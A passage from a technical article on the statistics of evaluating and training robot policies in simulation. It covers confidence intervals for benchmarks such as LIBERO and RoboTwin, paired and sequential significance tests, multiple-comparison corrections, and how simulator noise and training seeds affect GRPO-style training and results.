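| 0.8 in every state | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 in half the states, 0.6 in the other half | 5.7 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
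| 1 in 80% of states, 0 in the rest | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

In the first row, all states are equally difficult, so a repeat is as informative as a new state. In the last row, every attempt from the same state ends the same way, so nine of every ten episodes in the middle column add no information. For a given number of episodes, sampling new random states is never worse than repeating old ones.

Repeats can still be worthwhile if new states are expensive to prepare, for instance because the simulator has to rebuild the scene. If preparing a state takes *C* seconds and running an episode takes *c* seconds, the most efficient number of repeats is

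*r* = √( (*C*/*c*) · E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)] / Var(*p*ᵢ) )

For the policy in the second row, the two variance terms are 0.12 and 0.04. If preparing a state takes as long as running three episodes, the best choice is to run three episodes per state, which gives a variance 25% lower than running one per state in the same total time.

Repeats also let a researcher measure the two terms separately. Two attempts from state *i* have different outcomes with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so half the share of states with differing outcomes estimates E[*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)]. In Zhou and colleagues' two runs on RoboTwin, the outcome differed on 6.8% of the shared seeds, which gives an estimate of 0.034. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time has a total variance of 0.09 per episode, so 0.034 would be a little over a third of the total. The estimate includes the effects of both the policy's random actions and any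 numerical differences, because both could change between the two runs.

### What a fixed test set estimates

The formulas so far assume new initial states for every evaluation. If the list of states is fixed, as in LIBERO, and the question concerns only those states, variation between states no longer adds to the error, and only variation between repeated runs from the same state remains.

The binomial interval still applies to the success rate over all the positions that the benchmark's generator can produce, as long as LIBERO's developers drew the states at random and nobody has tuned the policy to them.

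A suite score averages over a fixed set of ten tasks, so the binomial interval does not describe how the policy would do on an eleventh. If the conclusion concerns only those ten, the interval is slightly too wide, because the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same in every evaluation. In an extreme case, a policy that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth will score exactly 90% every time.

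SimplerEnv's stacking test for the WidowX robot arm has only 24 starting states, arranged in a fixed grid. To get a baseline on their own hardware, Jiang and colleagues ran each of four policies 12 times from every state, for 288 episodes per policy. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 172 episodes (59.7%). Treating the episodes as independent gives a Wilson interval of 54–65%. But if the starting state entirely determined the outcome, there would be only 24 independent results, and the interval would be about 40–77%.

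The truth probably lies between these extremes. Let ρ be the share of the variance that comes from differences between states, Var(*p*ᵢ)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). Substituting this into the variance formula shows that the *mr* episodes are worth as much as

*n*_eff = *mr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 24 states and 12 repeats, a ρ of 0.1 gives about 137 effective episodes, and a ρ of 0.5 gives only 44. Nobody needs to know ρ to compute a sound standard error, though. The researcher can calculate the success rate for each state, treat the 24 rates as the data, and divide their standard deviation by √24. This includes both sources of variation automatically.

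Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals treat all 288 episodes as independent, even though the episodes repeat the same 24 grid states. The intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow for claims about stacking in general, although the repeats do add precision for claims about those 24 states alone. Even the corrected calculation can't guarantee that the grid represents other positions, because it assumes random sampling and the designers laid out the grid deliberately.

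### Redrawing the test set

Drawing a new set of initial states is a direct way to check whether a fixed set is representative. Jiang and colleagues did this for LIBERO with three policies. They first ran 2,000 episodes per policy across the four suites, using the official initial states. They then generated new states with the same program and ran 10,000 episodes on those.

| Policy | Official states | New states | Change in points (95% interval) |
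|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Forcing | 97.80% | 97.18% | −0.62 (−1.27 to +0.18) |
| SimVLA | 97.30% | 97.60% | +0.30 (−0.40 to +1.15) |
| π₀.₅ (LeRobot version) | 97.55% | 97.41% | −0.14 (−0.82 to +0.69) |

One score rose on the new positions, and the intervals for all three changes include zero. The scores should have fallen if developers had tuned these policies to the official positions, so the official LIBERO states seem to be a fair sample of what the generator produces. But the test cannot exclude a small effect. Spatial Forcing might have lost as much as 1.3 points, which matters when the best published results for the four suites range from 98.8% to 100%.

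CALVIN's score is the average number of tasks completed in a chain of five. Each chain scores between 0 and 5, so the standard error uses the measured variance of the chain scores in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Jiang and colleagues compared the 1,000 official chains with two new sets of 1,000 from the official generator.

| Policy | Official chains | New chains | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.165 | 4.180 | +0.015 |
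| GR-1 | 3.244 | 3.137 | −0.107 |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.367 | 2.298 | −0.069 |

Even the largest change, a drop of 0.107, could be due to chance. GR-1 completed all five tasks in 431 of the official chains and averaged 3.244, so the standard deviation of its chain scores must be at least 1.5. If the new chains vary about as much, the 95% margin for the change is at least ±0.12, slightly larger than the drop.

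These experiments drew new samples from the same generators, so they only tested whether the policies had adapted to particular samples. A generator that covers a narrow range of positions will produce equally narrow new test sets, and a policy that works only within that range will pass them all.

### What published results report

The usual number of episodes differs widely between benchmarks. The table lists the protocols that Jiang and colleagues followed, and RoboLab's. The margins are 1.96 standard errors at a success rate of 90%, assuming all episodes are independent.

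| Benchmark | Episodes per task | Total episodes | Margin for one task | Margin for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab | 10 | 1,200 | ±19 points | ±1.7 points |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX tasks | 24 | 96 | ±12 points | ±6.0 points |
| LIBERO, one suite | 50 | 500 | ±8.3 points | ±2.6 points |
| RoboCasa | 50 | 1,200 | ±8.3 points | ±1.7 points |
| RoboTwin 2.0, one setting | 100 | 5,000 | ±5.9 points | ±0.8 points |

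According to Jiang and colleagues, most papers report only a total score, usually an average success rate. One run over a LIBERO suite has 500 episodes, so a lead of 0.2 percentage points may come from a single episode. Some papers average several runs over the same test set with different seeds. Three runs over a LIBERO suite produce 1,500 episodes but reuse the same 500 initial states, so the effective number of episodes is between 500 and 1,500.

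Papers that do report uncertainty differ in how they calculate and present it. *Embedding Morphology into Transformers for Cross-Robot Policy Learning* (Suzuki, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven policy designs on three simulated tasks and gives a 95% margin beside every success rate. The baseline scored 18.3% ± 4.4 on the first task, and the margins for single tasks match the simple formula with 300 episodes each. The baseline's three-task average, 19.7% ± 4.5, has a similar margin, although it would rest on 900 episodes. If those episodes are independent and the conclusion concerns only these three tasks, the margin should be about ±2.6. The published margins therefore seem to understate how precisely the experiment measured the averages.

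*Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 ways of converting robot movements into discrete tokens that a language model can predict. Its main table gives success rates on three simulated benchmarks without margins of error, while a smaller table for LIBERO includes them. For two tasks on a real robot, the paper reports the number of successes out of 30, so readers can calculate intervals. With one conversion method, its new training technique raised the number of successful cube stackings from 1 to 19, and the Wilson intervals (1–17% and 46–78%) are far apart. With another, the number rose from 14 to 17, and the intervals (30–64% and 39–73%) mostly overlap.

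These margins apply to a single trained policy. Retraining the same design with another seed could change the score by more than the margin, and running more episodes of the first policy would not reveal that difference.

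## When is one policy really better than another?

How precisely a test can measure the difference between two policies depends on whether they faced the same episodes. If A and B stand for the measured success rates of two policies, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two scores tend to rise and fall together. If each policy gets its own random initial states, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. In a paired evaluation, both policies start from the same states. A bowl at the edge of the arm's reach is hard for either policy, so a test set with many such bowls lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared variation.

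Suppose two policies each succeed in 90% of episodes, and a researcher runs 500 episodes with each. If the policies start from separately drawn states, the standard error of the difference in success rates is 1.9 percentage points. Starting both policies from the same 500 states lowers it to 1.3 points if the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. Without pairing, that precision would take 1,000 episodes per policy.

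The method of common random numbers extends this idea to all the other random draws. Both policies also get the same friction values, the same camera noise and, if they sample their actions, the same random numbers for sampling.

### Why a shared seed helps less than expected

Shared random numbers raise the covariance only if they affect both policies in the same way. Two policies move the arm differently starting at the first step. By step 57, one may be closing the gripper while the other is still approaching the bowl, so the same burst of camera noise can spoil one policy's grasp without affecting the other's.

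Numerical non-determinism lowers the covariance further, because rounding errors differ between the two runs even when every seed matches. For example, two policies might always succeed from 80% of the initial states and succeed half the time from the other 20%, giving each a 90% success rate. If the initial state and shared seed determined the borderline outcomes in the same way for both policies, the measured difference would always be zero. If rounding and contact determine those outcomes separately in each run, the correlation between the policies' outcomes falls to 0.44. The standard error of the difference over 500 episodes is then 1.4 points, not much better than the 1.9 points from using separate initial states for each policy.

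Even the same policy can score differently when it is run twice. When Zhou and colleagues repeated a RoboTwin run, 6.8% of outcomes changed. At that rate, the difference in success rate between two runs of 500 episodes has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, although the true difference is zero.

Pairing remains valid when the trajectories diverge, but the comparison becomes less precise. Running the two policies on different machines is riskier, because if one machine's graphics driver lowers the success rate, it affects only one policy, and running more episodes will not remove the error.

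### Identical totals, different verdicts

Jiang and colleagues use a paired Wald test, which divides B's lead by its estimated standard error. For success or failure on *S* shared episodes, only the episodes with different outcomes count towards the lead. Let *d* be the number that B wins minus the number it loses, and *s* the number it wins plus the number it loses. Then

*Z* = *d* / √( *S*/(*S* − 1) · (*s* − *d*²/*S*) )

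A one-sided test at the 5% level declares B better if *Z* exceeds 1.645. Suppose A succeeds in 475 of 500 episodes and B in 485. Those totals fit both columns of this table:

| Episodes | B loses none | B loses 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 475 | 460 |
| Only B succeeds | 10 | 25 |
| Only A succeeds | 0 | 15 |
| Both fail | 15 | 0 |
| *Z* | 3.2 | 1.6 |

A paper would report 95% and 97% for both columns. In the left column, *d* and *s* are both 10, so *Z* = 10/√(1.002 × 9.8) ≈ 3.2. In the right column, *s* is 40, so *Z* = 10/√(1.002 × 39.8) ≈ 1.6, which is just below the cutoff.

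Comparing the results to coin tosses gives a similar answer. If the policies were equally good, B would have a 50% chance of winning each episode in which their outcomes differ. The probability of B winning ten out of ten such episodes would then be 0.1%, and the probability of it winning at least 25 out of 40 would be 7.7%.

If the policies had run on separate states, the researcher would need a two-sample test, which estimates each policy's variance separately. With the same totals, that test also gives a *Z* of about 1.6. Pairing gains nothing in the right-hand column, because the two policies never fail on the same episode.

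For a benchmark with several tasks, Jiang and colleagues estimate the variance within each task and add up the results. Differences between tasks, such as B gaining ten points on one and nothing on another, are not noise, because every evaluation includes the same tasks.

### What published totals can prove

Readers cannot calculate *Z* from published totals, but Jiang and colleagues worked out the range of values it could take. The totals fix B's lead, but the number of episodes with differing outcomes can vary. It is smallest when B succeeds wherever A does, and largest when the two policies share as few successes as possible. With several tasks, they also use a computer to search every way of dividing the successes among the tasks. The lead is provably significant if *Z* exceeds the cutoff even in the least favourable case, and it cannot be significant if *Z* falls short even in the most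 favourable case. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

On 500 shared episodes, a lead of one or two episodes can never pass this test. The lead large enough to pass regardless of the individual outcomes depends on the previous best score. The table treats the 500 episodes as one group.

| Previous best | Smallest lead that always passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36 episodes (7.2 points) |
| 90% | 16 episodes (3.2 points) |
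| 95% | 11 episodes (2.2 points) |
| 98% | 7 episodes (1.4 points) |
| 99% | 5 episodes (1.0 point), a perfect score |

Some records are now too high for any later policy to beat by a statistically significant margin. The best published score on LIBERO's Spatial suite is 99.8%, or 499 successes out of 500, so no later policy can lead by more than one episode. On SimplerEnv's four WidowX tasks, X-VLA's reported score is 95.8% and the best published score is 97.9%. These scores correspond to 92 and 94 successes out of 96, and that difference would not be significant whichever episodes each policy completed.

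Jiang and colleagues then applied the bounds to published claims of a new record. They compared each new policy with the previous best score reported in that policy's paper, using a 5% significance level and pooling three of the LIBERO suites.

| Benchmark | Episodes in a standard score | Provably significant records |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 500 per suite | 19.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 96 | 19.7% |
| RoboCasa | 1,200 | 53.3% |
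| RoboTwin 2.0 | 5,000 per setting | 73.7% |

They attribute the higher shares partly to RoboCasa and RoboTwin having fewer published results, which leaves larger gaps between scores. The larger number of episodes should also raise the shares.

The audit classes 80% of LIBERO records as not provable from the totals, but they may still be real. "Not provable from the totals" means that some possible set of outcomes would fail the test, even if that set is unlikely. For example, 16 different splits of wins and losses fit policy B's lead of 485 over 475, and 14 of them pass. The lead fails the test only if the two policies have fewer than two failures in common, and policies often fail on the same hard states. The audit would still class this lead as inconclusive. It also treats a score averaged over several runs as a single run, which ignores the extra episodes.

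The Wald test is lenient when two policies' outcomes differ on only a few episodes, because its normal approximation is poor there. On 500 episodes, a policy passes the test if it wins three and ties the rest, although a fair coin gives three heads in a row one time in eight.

Jiang and colleagues want benchmarks with fixed test sets to require per-episode outcomes, which would settle most of the inconclusive cases. They also want each benchmark's official protocol to state how large a lead must be to count as an improvement.

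### Planning for a small difference

A comparison can also fail because it is too small to detect a real improvement. A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the measured gap has to be at least 1.96 standard errors. In 20% of experiments, chance makes the measured gap fall short of the true one by more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gap Δ must therefore be about 2.80 standard errors. With *n* independent episodes per policy, this gives

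*n* = 2.80² · (*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)) / Δ²

Distinguishing a 95% policy from a 96% one takes *n* = 7.85 × 0.0859/0.0001, or about 6,700 episodes per policy. Larger gaps take far fewer, about 430 per policy for 90% versus 95% and about 385 for 50% versus 60%.

A paired evaluation replaces the sum of the two variances with the share of episodes whose outcomes differ, minus Δ². If 3% of outcomes differ between the 95% and 96% policies, about 2,300 shared episodes are enough. If 6.8% differ, as in the two RoboTwin runs of one policy, about 5,300 are needed, only a fifth fewer than without pairing.

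With 500 independent episodes per policy, the size of one LIBERO suite, the test would detect the one-point gap only about 12% of the time. The measured gap would have to exceed 2.6 points to reach significance. Small experiments that find a significant improvement therefore tend to exaggerate it.

Tests on real robots also need many trials to detect small differences. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, compared two open robot policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate. Octo succeeded in 68 of 100 trials and OpenVLA in 76, which was not a significant difference. They estimate that confirming a gap of this size would require planning for about 500 trials per policy, roughly ten times the usual number in robotics.

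### Stopping early without cheating

The formula requires a guess at the size of the gap, and a wrong guess wastes episodes or leaves too few. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference is significant makes a false alarm more likely, because each check is another chance for one. If two policies are equally good and a researcher tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%. Snyder and colleagues confirmed the problem in computer-generated data by repeating Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, as results came in.

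Their own test, STEP, lets the researcher check the result after every trial. The researcher first chooses a maximum number of trials and an overall false-alarm rate, such as 5%. For each trial, the program calculates how likely two equally good policies are to reach each possible pair of success counts. It marks as many pairs as possible as stopping points while keeping the accumulated risk of a false alarm within a limit that rises by the same amount each trial. The program does this before the first trial, so the researcher only has to look up the current counts during testing.

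In SimplerEnv, they compared two sizes of Octo with a limit of 500 trials per task and a false-alarm rate of 1% for each task:

| Task | Octo-Base | Octo-Small | Trials per policy until STEP decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 8.4% | 38.6% | 36 |
| Eggplant in basket | 40.0% | 56.4% | 131 |
| Stack cubes | 0.0% | 3.0% | 225 |

STEP needed 392 trials per policy in total, instead of the 1,500 in the fixed plan. However, it tracks only the two success counts, so it cannot use the covariance between policies that share initial states.

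Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced a test called N-SCORE that also handles partial credit and continuous rewards. It works like a series of bets on B. The evidence starts at 1, and after each pair of episodes the program multiplies it by

1 + ξ · (B's score − A's score)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the stake ξ, also between 0 and 1, may depend only on earlier results. If B is no better than A, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore stop and declare B better as soon as the evidence reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

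With a constant stake of 0.5, each win multiplies the evidence by 1.5, so eight wins without a loss bring it to 25.6. In the earlier example with 25 wins and 15 losses, the evidence ends at only about 3.5 even with the best constant stake, 0.25. Pairs with equal scores leave the evidence unchanged. Because the guarantee depends only on the expected difference within each pair, it should also hold when both policies start from the same state.

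Snyder and colleagues applied the test to existing data from five long simulated tasks, for which the fixed plan required 2,000 episodes. Sequential tests of success or failure needed 25–35% fewer. With partial credit for completed subtasks, N-SCORE needed about 600 episodes, or 70% fewer. But this faster test compares average partial credit rather than success rates, and a policy can complete more subtasks on average yet finish the whole task less often.

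The number of episodes needed also varied widely in comparisons of rewards. To compare policies trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and DDPG, N-SCORE needed eight episodes per policy on MuJoCo's HalfCheetah task and 267 on its inverted pendulum task, where the policies performed similarly but their performance was highly variable.

Both tests assume that episodes are independent and come from one fixed distribution, but a simulator can easily break this assumption. If the evaluation script finishes all the episodes of one task before starting the next, a test that stops early may reflect only the first task. In parallel simulation, successful episodes end early while failures run until the time limit, so the first results contain too many successes. Researchers can avoid both problems by shuffling episodes across tasks and analysing them in the order they started.

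### Comparing many policies

Testing many pairs of policies also makes a false alarm more likely. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which keeps the probability of any false alarm to at most 5%. But five policies form ten pairs and 20 policies form 190, so the significance threshold for each comparison soon becomes very strict.

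Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee but loses less power. It sorts the comparisons by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real difference. With ten comparisons, the smallest *p*-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

For example, the five policies that Yang and colleagues tested on RoboLab scored 28.0%, 15.5%, 7.2%, 5.0% and 3.4% over 1,200 episodes each. If all the episodes are independent, the top two are more than seven standard errors apart, and that gap would survive any correction. The gap between 7.2% and 5.0% has a *p*-value of about 0.026, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. Bonferroni requires a value below 0.005. Holm's procedure requires only 0.025 here, because eight of the ten pairs have already passed, but the gap narrowly misses that too. A paired test might separate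 the two policies, since all five faced the same tasks.

A claim that one policy is better on every task needs no correction for multiple tests if it is made only when every individual test supports it. Snyder and colleagues made such a claim for Octo-Small on three tasks, and reported an overall error rate of 3% by adding up the three 1% rates. The overall rate is at most 1%, because if Octo-Small is no better on one of the tasks, a false claim requires a false positive on that task.

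*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines sequential testing with a generalization of Holm's procedure. When the evidence settles a pair of policies, the method passes that pair's share of the permitted error to the remaining pairs, and it uses the current shares to choose which policy to run next. In computer-generated data with ten policies, it settled all 45 pairs after 3,259 episodes, compared with 5,191 for a sequential test with the Bonferroni correction. With five policies, the saving was under 8%.

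Simulated scores can guide this process when the final tests use real robots. AnyRank uses them to divide the permitted error among the pairs at the start, and the result remains valid even if a prediction is wrong. In a towel-folding test, predictions from a learned video simulator had a correlation of 0.89 with real performance but reduced the number of robot trials only from 204 to 195.

AnyRank may also leave policies unranked. With 5,106 evaluations of seven policies from RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark, it could not separate the top five while keeping the probability of any wrong ranking below 10%. Badithela and colleagues compared AnyRank with Bradley–Terry models, which turn pairwise preferences into a score for each policy. RoboArena uses this type of model for its leaderboard. The Bradley–Terry models ranked all seven policies, but every version changed the order as more data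 came in.

Neither Holm's procedure nor AnyRank can correct for comparisons that nobody reports. The count should include every variant and checkpoint the researchers tried, even if the paper reports only the winner. The same problem affects whole fields. If none of the 79 papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026 had improved on the previous best, and each had tested one new policy at the 5% level, about four would still have found a significant improvement.

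## Does simulator noise harm training?

Significance tests compare finished policies, but simulated rewards also determine what a policy learns. Whether noise harms training depends on where it enters. It can scatter the reward around its correct value or make objects move slightly differently between attempts. The simulator can also make the same error every time the policy moves in a particular way.

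### Random error in the reward

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises the expected return (the sum of the rewards in an episode). In its simplest form, the estimate from one episode is

*ĝ* = (*R* − *b*) · ∇ log π(actions)

Here *R* is the return, *b* is a baseline such as the average return, and ∇ log π(actions) is the direction that makes the episode's actions more probable. The update makes those actions more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

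Suppose numerical error adds a random amount ε to the return, and ε averages zero whatever the policy does. The policy-gradient estimate gains the term ε · ∇ log π(actions), which also averages zero, so the policy still moves in the right direction on average, but the estimate is noisier. If returns have a standard deviation of 100 without the error, and the independent error has a standard deviation of 5, the variance of the return rises from 10,000 to 10,025, or 0.25%. The variance of the gradient rises by about the same percentage, as long as the size of ∇ log π(actions) is unrelated to the return. An update that uses 1,000 episodes would need three more to offset the added variance.

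The same error matters more when returns vary less. If a well-trained policy's returns have a standard deviation of only 10, an error with a standard deviation of 5 adds 25% to the variance.

Algorithms that take a maximum over noisy estimates can also turn random error into bias. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the return from each available action, and the training target includes the highest of these predictions. If two actions are both worth 100 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the higher estimate averages 102.8. Training on many samples shrinks the errors, but the remaining errors still bias the target upwards.

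### Random and systematic errors in the physics

If a rounding difference changes the motion, the same actions no longer always lead to the same result, though the reward may be correct for what happened. The policy then learns to maximize its average return over the possible results, which can favour different behaviour. Suppose a fast grasp earns 100 points but works only if the finger lands within 1 millimetre of its target, while a slower grasp earns 90 and tolerates 5 millimetres. In an exact simulator, the fast grasp is better. If the finger's position varies with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the fast grasp succeeds 68% of the time and earns 68 points on average, so the slower grasp is better. Rounding errors rarely reach a millimetre unless contact amplifies them, so this effect should be small during most of an episode.

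A systematic error does more damage than random noise because it changes the expected gradient. Suppose a fault in the contact physics adds 20 points to the reward whenever the arm presses the bowl into the table. The policy will learn to press, just as it would if a designer had added the points deliberately. Running more episodes or making the simulator deterministic does not remove the error.

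### One chance failure among eight episodes

Random error can have a much larger effect when an algorithm rescales rewards within a small group. This is common in training vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Several recent methods build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several attempts at the same problem instead of learning a separate baseline. *Vision-G1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about images, gives the calculation for rewards of 1 and 0:

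advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces *R* − *b* in the gradient. For a robot, a group might be eight episodes from the same initial state.

| Outcomes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | 0 | – |
| 7 successes, 1 failure | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 4 successes, 4 failures | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 success, 7 failures | +2.65 | −0.38 |

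If all eight episodes succeed, the group has no effect on the policy. If a rounding difference makes the gripper drop the bowl in one of them, that episode gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others about +0.4. The update then makes the failed episode's actions less likely, although they may have been as good as the rest.

This is still noise, not bias, as long as the failure is equally likely to hit any of the eight episodes. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so chance failures favour no action on average. But the squared advantages add up to 8 in every group with mixed outcomes, so a group with a single accidental failure has as much total weight as one split four–four by a real difference between good and bad grasps.

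The effect should be largest for policies that almost always succeed. If the only failures are numerical accidents in 1% of episodes, about 8% of groups contain at least one, and the entire update comes from those groups. A policy that almost always fails has the opposite problem, because an episode that succeeds through a lucky bounce gets an advantage of +2.6.

Rewards that depend on time can cause the same problem even when every episode succeeds. With the reward of −1 per step from *eRLT*, seven episodes that succeed at step 88 collect −87 each. If rounding delays the eighth by one step, it collects −88. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the difference, so this episode also gets −2.65 and the others +0.38. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this has little effect when the difference is a whole step.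 An error that shifts all eight rewards equally, however, disappears when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

An engineer can measure the simulator's share of this noise by running one episode eight times with every seed fixed. If the system repeats exactly, all eight rewards match and every advantage is zero.

### How recent methods change the reward

*Z-1* (2026) uses GRPO after supervised training to improve a vision-language-action model in the RoboCasa kitchen simulator. One of its changes, Shared-Prefix GRPO, alters how the software constructs each group of episodes. If episodes share their opening steps, numerical differences can arise only after they branch. But if the software branches by loading a saved state, it must also restore the solver's starting guess.

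*Z-1* also omits the KL regularizer that *Vision-G1* uses to penalize moving too far from a reference policy. Chance failures push the policy in random directions, and without this penalty no term in the objective pulls it back towards its starting point.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize GRPO in *SRPO* for relying only on the final outcome, which provides little information for learning. Their method also rewards failed episodes for progress, estimated by comparing them with successful episodes in the same batch. This could reduce the effect of a late accident. Suppose four of eight episodes succeed, three fail early with a progress reward of 0.2, and one drops the bowl just above the plate and gets 0.9. After group normalization, the late failure has an advantage of +0.56, compared with −1 under a plain success reward. However, if the other seven episodes all succeed and score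 exactly 1, the late failure has an advantage of −2.65 whether its reward is 0.9 or 0.

Noise can also affect training when every action in an episode gets the same advantage. If the bowl slips by chance at step 90, the 89 earlier actions also become less likely. *TGRPO* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) combines episode-level and step-level advantages. The step-level advantages could limit the penalty to the actions around the slip, if the step rewards distinguish those actions from the earlier ones.

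### Why the same seed can produce different policies

Training is more sensitive to rounding than testing is, because differences in the policy's weights carry over from one episode to the next. Even with the same seed, two training runs can compute gradients that differ in the last digit, which makes their network weights differ too. Both networks may still output the same actions at first, but eventually their actions differ in some state. The robots then collect different experience, and the next updates differ by much more than a rounding error.

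Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) called this the cascading effect in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and measured it in the Atari game Breakout. They built a fully deterministic version of deep Q-learning, then allowed one source of randomness at a time. For each source, they trained five networks for 20 million steps and tested each network on 100 episodes every 250,000 steps. The table gives the five networks' average score and the standard deviation as a percentage of that average.

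| What varied between the five runs | Score at the end of training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 (0%) | 146.7 (0%) |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 (12.4%) | 141.9 (6.2%) |
| Random exploratory actions | 126.9 (16.9%) | 148.6 (11.4%) |
| Sampling of past experience | 132.8 (6.7%) | 153.4 (21.5%) |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 (43.6%) | 131.2 (23.6%) |
| Game randomness | 29.0 (37.7%) | 33.6 (26.0%) |

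The five networks in the GPU group had the same seeds and initial weights, and the game was deterministic. Their experiences were identical for tens of thousands of steps, but their final scores had a standard deviation of 15.7 points.

The ranking of the sources of variance is uncertain because each standard deviation comes from only five runs. If final scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the GPU standard deviation runs from about 7% to 36%. Nagarajan and colleagues found that initial weights caused more variance than GPU arithmetic, but only at the 10% significance level.

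The game-randomness group is hard to compare with the others because the researchers also changed the task. The game had a 25% probability of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the agent's previous action, which is a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

Breakout has no contact solver, so the percentages do not apply to a robot. In a non-deterministic physics simulator, both the simulated motion and the network can introduce differences between runs, and contact may amplify them within the first episode. The networks would then share far less early experience than they did in Breakout.

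The deterministic score of 146.7 is more than one standard deviation above the average of the GPU group, which used the same seeds. The deterministic setting reproduced one favourable result five times, but that result is weak evidence of how well the algorithm usually works. Nagarajan and colleagues also ran their deterministic code on a second machine with a different type of GPU and different software, and got a different learning curve.

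Numerical noise causes the most trouble when a researcher changes one part of an algorithm, retrains with the same seed and attributes any difference to the change. With a standard deviation of 15.7 points per run, the difference between two runs of identical code has a standard deviation of about 22 points. Two runs could therefore differ by more than 40 points, a third of the average score, even if the change had no effect.

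### How many times to train

The remedy is to train several times with different seeds. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, tested how many runs this takes. CRAX is a set of simulated safety tasks, such as steering around hazards or making a six-legged robot walk without using certain feet. They trained eight algorithms on eight tasks with 20 training seeds each, for 500 million steps per run. They measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval as a percentage of the average score, then averaged that percentage over algorithms, tasks, and the two scores, reward and cost (a measure of unsafe behaviour).

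| Training seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | about 40% |
| 5 | about 22% |

The interval is very wide with two or three runs partly because so few runs give a poor estimate of the spread between runs. With Student's *t*-distribution, the standard method for small samples, the half-width is 9.0 sample standard deviations for two runs, 2.5 for three and 1.2 for five. Halving the five-run figure takes about 13 runs.

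The half-width varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on the two easiest tasks and 30% on the three hardest. On the hardest tasks it stayed near 30% even with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. If one training run in five fails completely, a researcher who stops after three runs has a 51% chance of seeing no failures and getting a misleadingly narrow interval.

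The variation in CRAX probably comes mostly from the seeds rather than the simulator, because CRAX runs on MJX, which showed no measurable variation between runs in the test with the ball and cubes. A non-deterministic simulator would not necessarily widen these intervals much. If a rounding difference eventually has the same effect as a new seed, it changes which result each run gets without changing the range of possible results.

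Many robotics papers use fewer than ten training runs. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, trained simulated humanoids to imitate recorded human movements, with five runs per task. On a task that combined reaching a target with punching, their method averaged a return of 3.6, with a standard deviation of 2.64 across runs. AMP, the established method they compared it with, averaged 3.85, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The 95% margins for these averages are about ±3.3 and ±0.9, so the experiment cannot show which method is better on this task.

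Liang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics*, trained robot policies on demonstrations and reported averages over three training seeds. On two of their tasks, they tested each policy 50 times under each timing condition. With *k* trained policies and *n* test episodes each, the variance of the average is

σ²_train/*k* + *p*(1 − *p*)/(*kn*)

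Here σ_train is the standard deviation of the true success rate between training runs, and *p* is the average success rate. If σ_train is 5 percentage points and *p* is 88%, testing three policies for 50 episodes each gives a standard error of 3.9 points. Running ten times as many episodes per policy lowers it only to 3.0 points, because extra episodes don't reduce the variation between training runs. Testing nine policies for 50 episodes each lowers it to 2.3 points.

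Extra seeds do not correct a poor choice of settings, so even a narrow interval can mislead if the algorithm is badly tuned. On a CRAX block-pushing task, changing one PPO setting that limits the size of each policy update raised the rewards of three algorithms from 25–34 to about 81. This moved them ahead of FOCOPS, one of the two strongest algorithms in the overall comparison.

### When the reward has no usable slope

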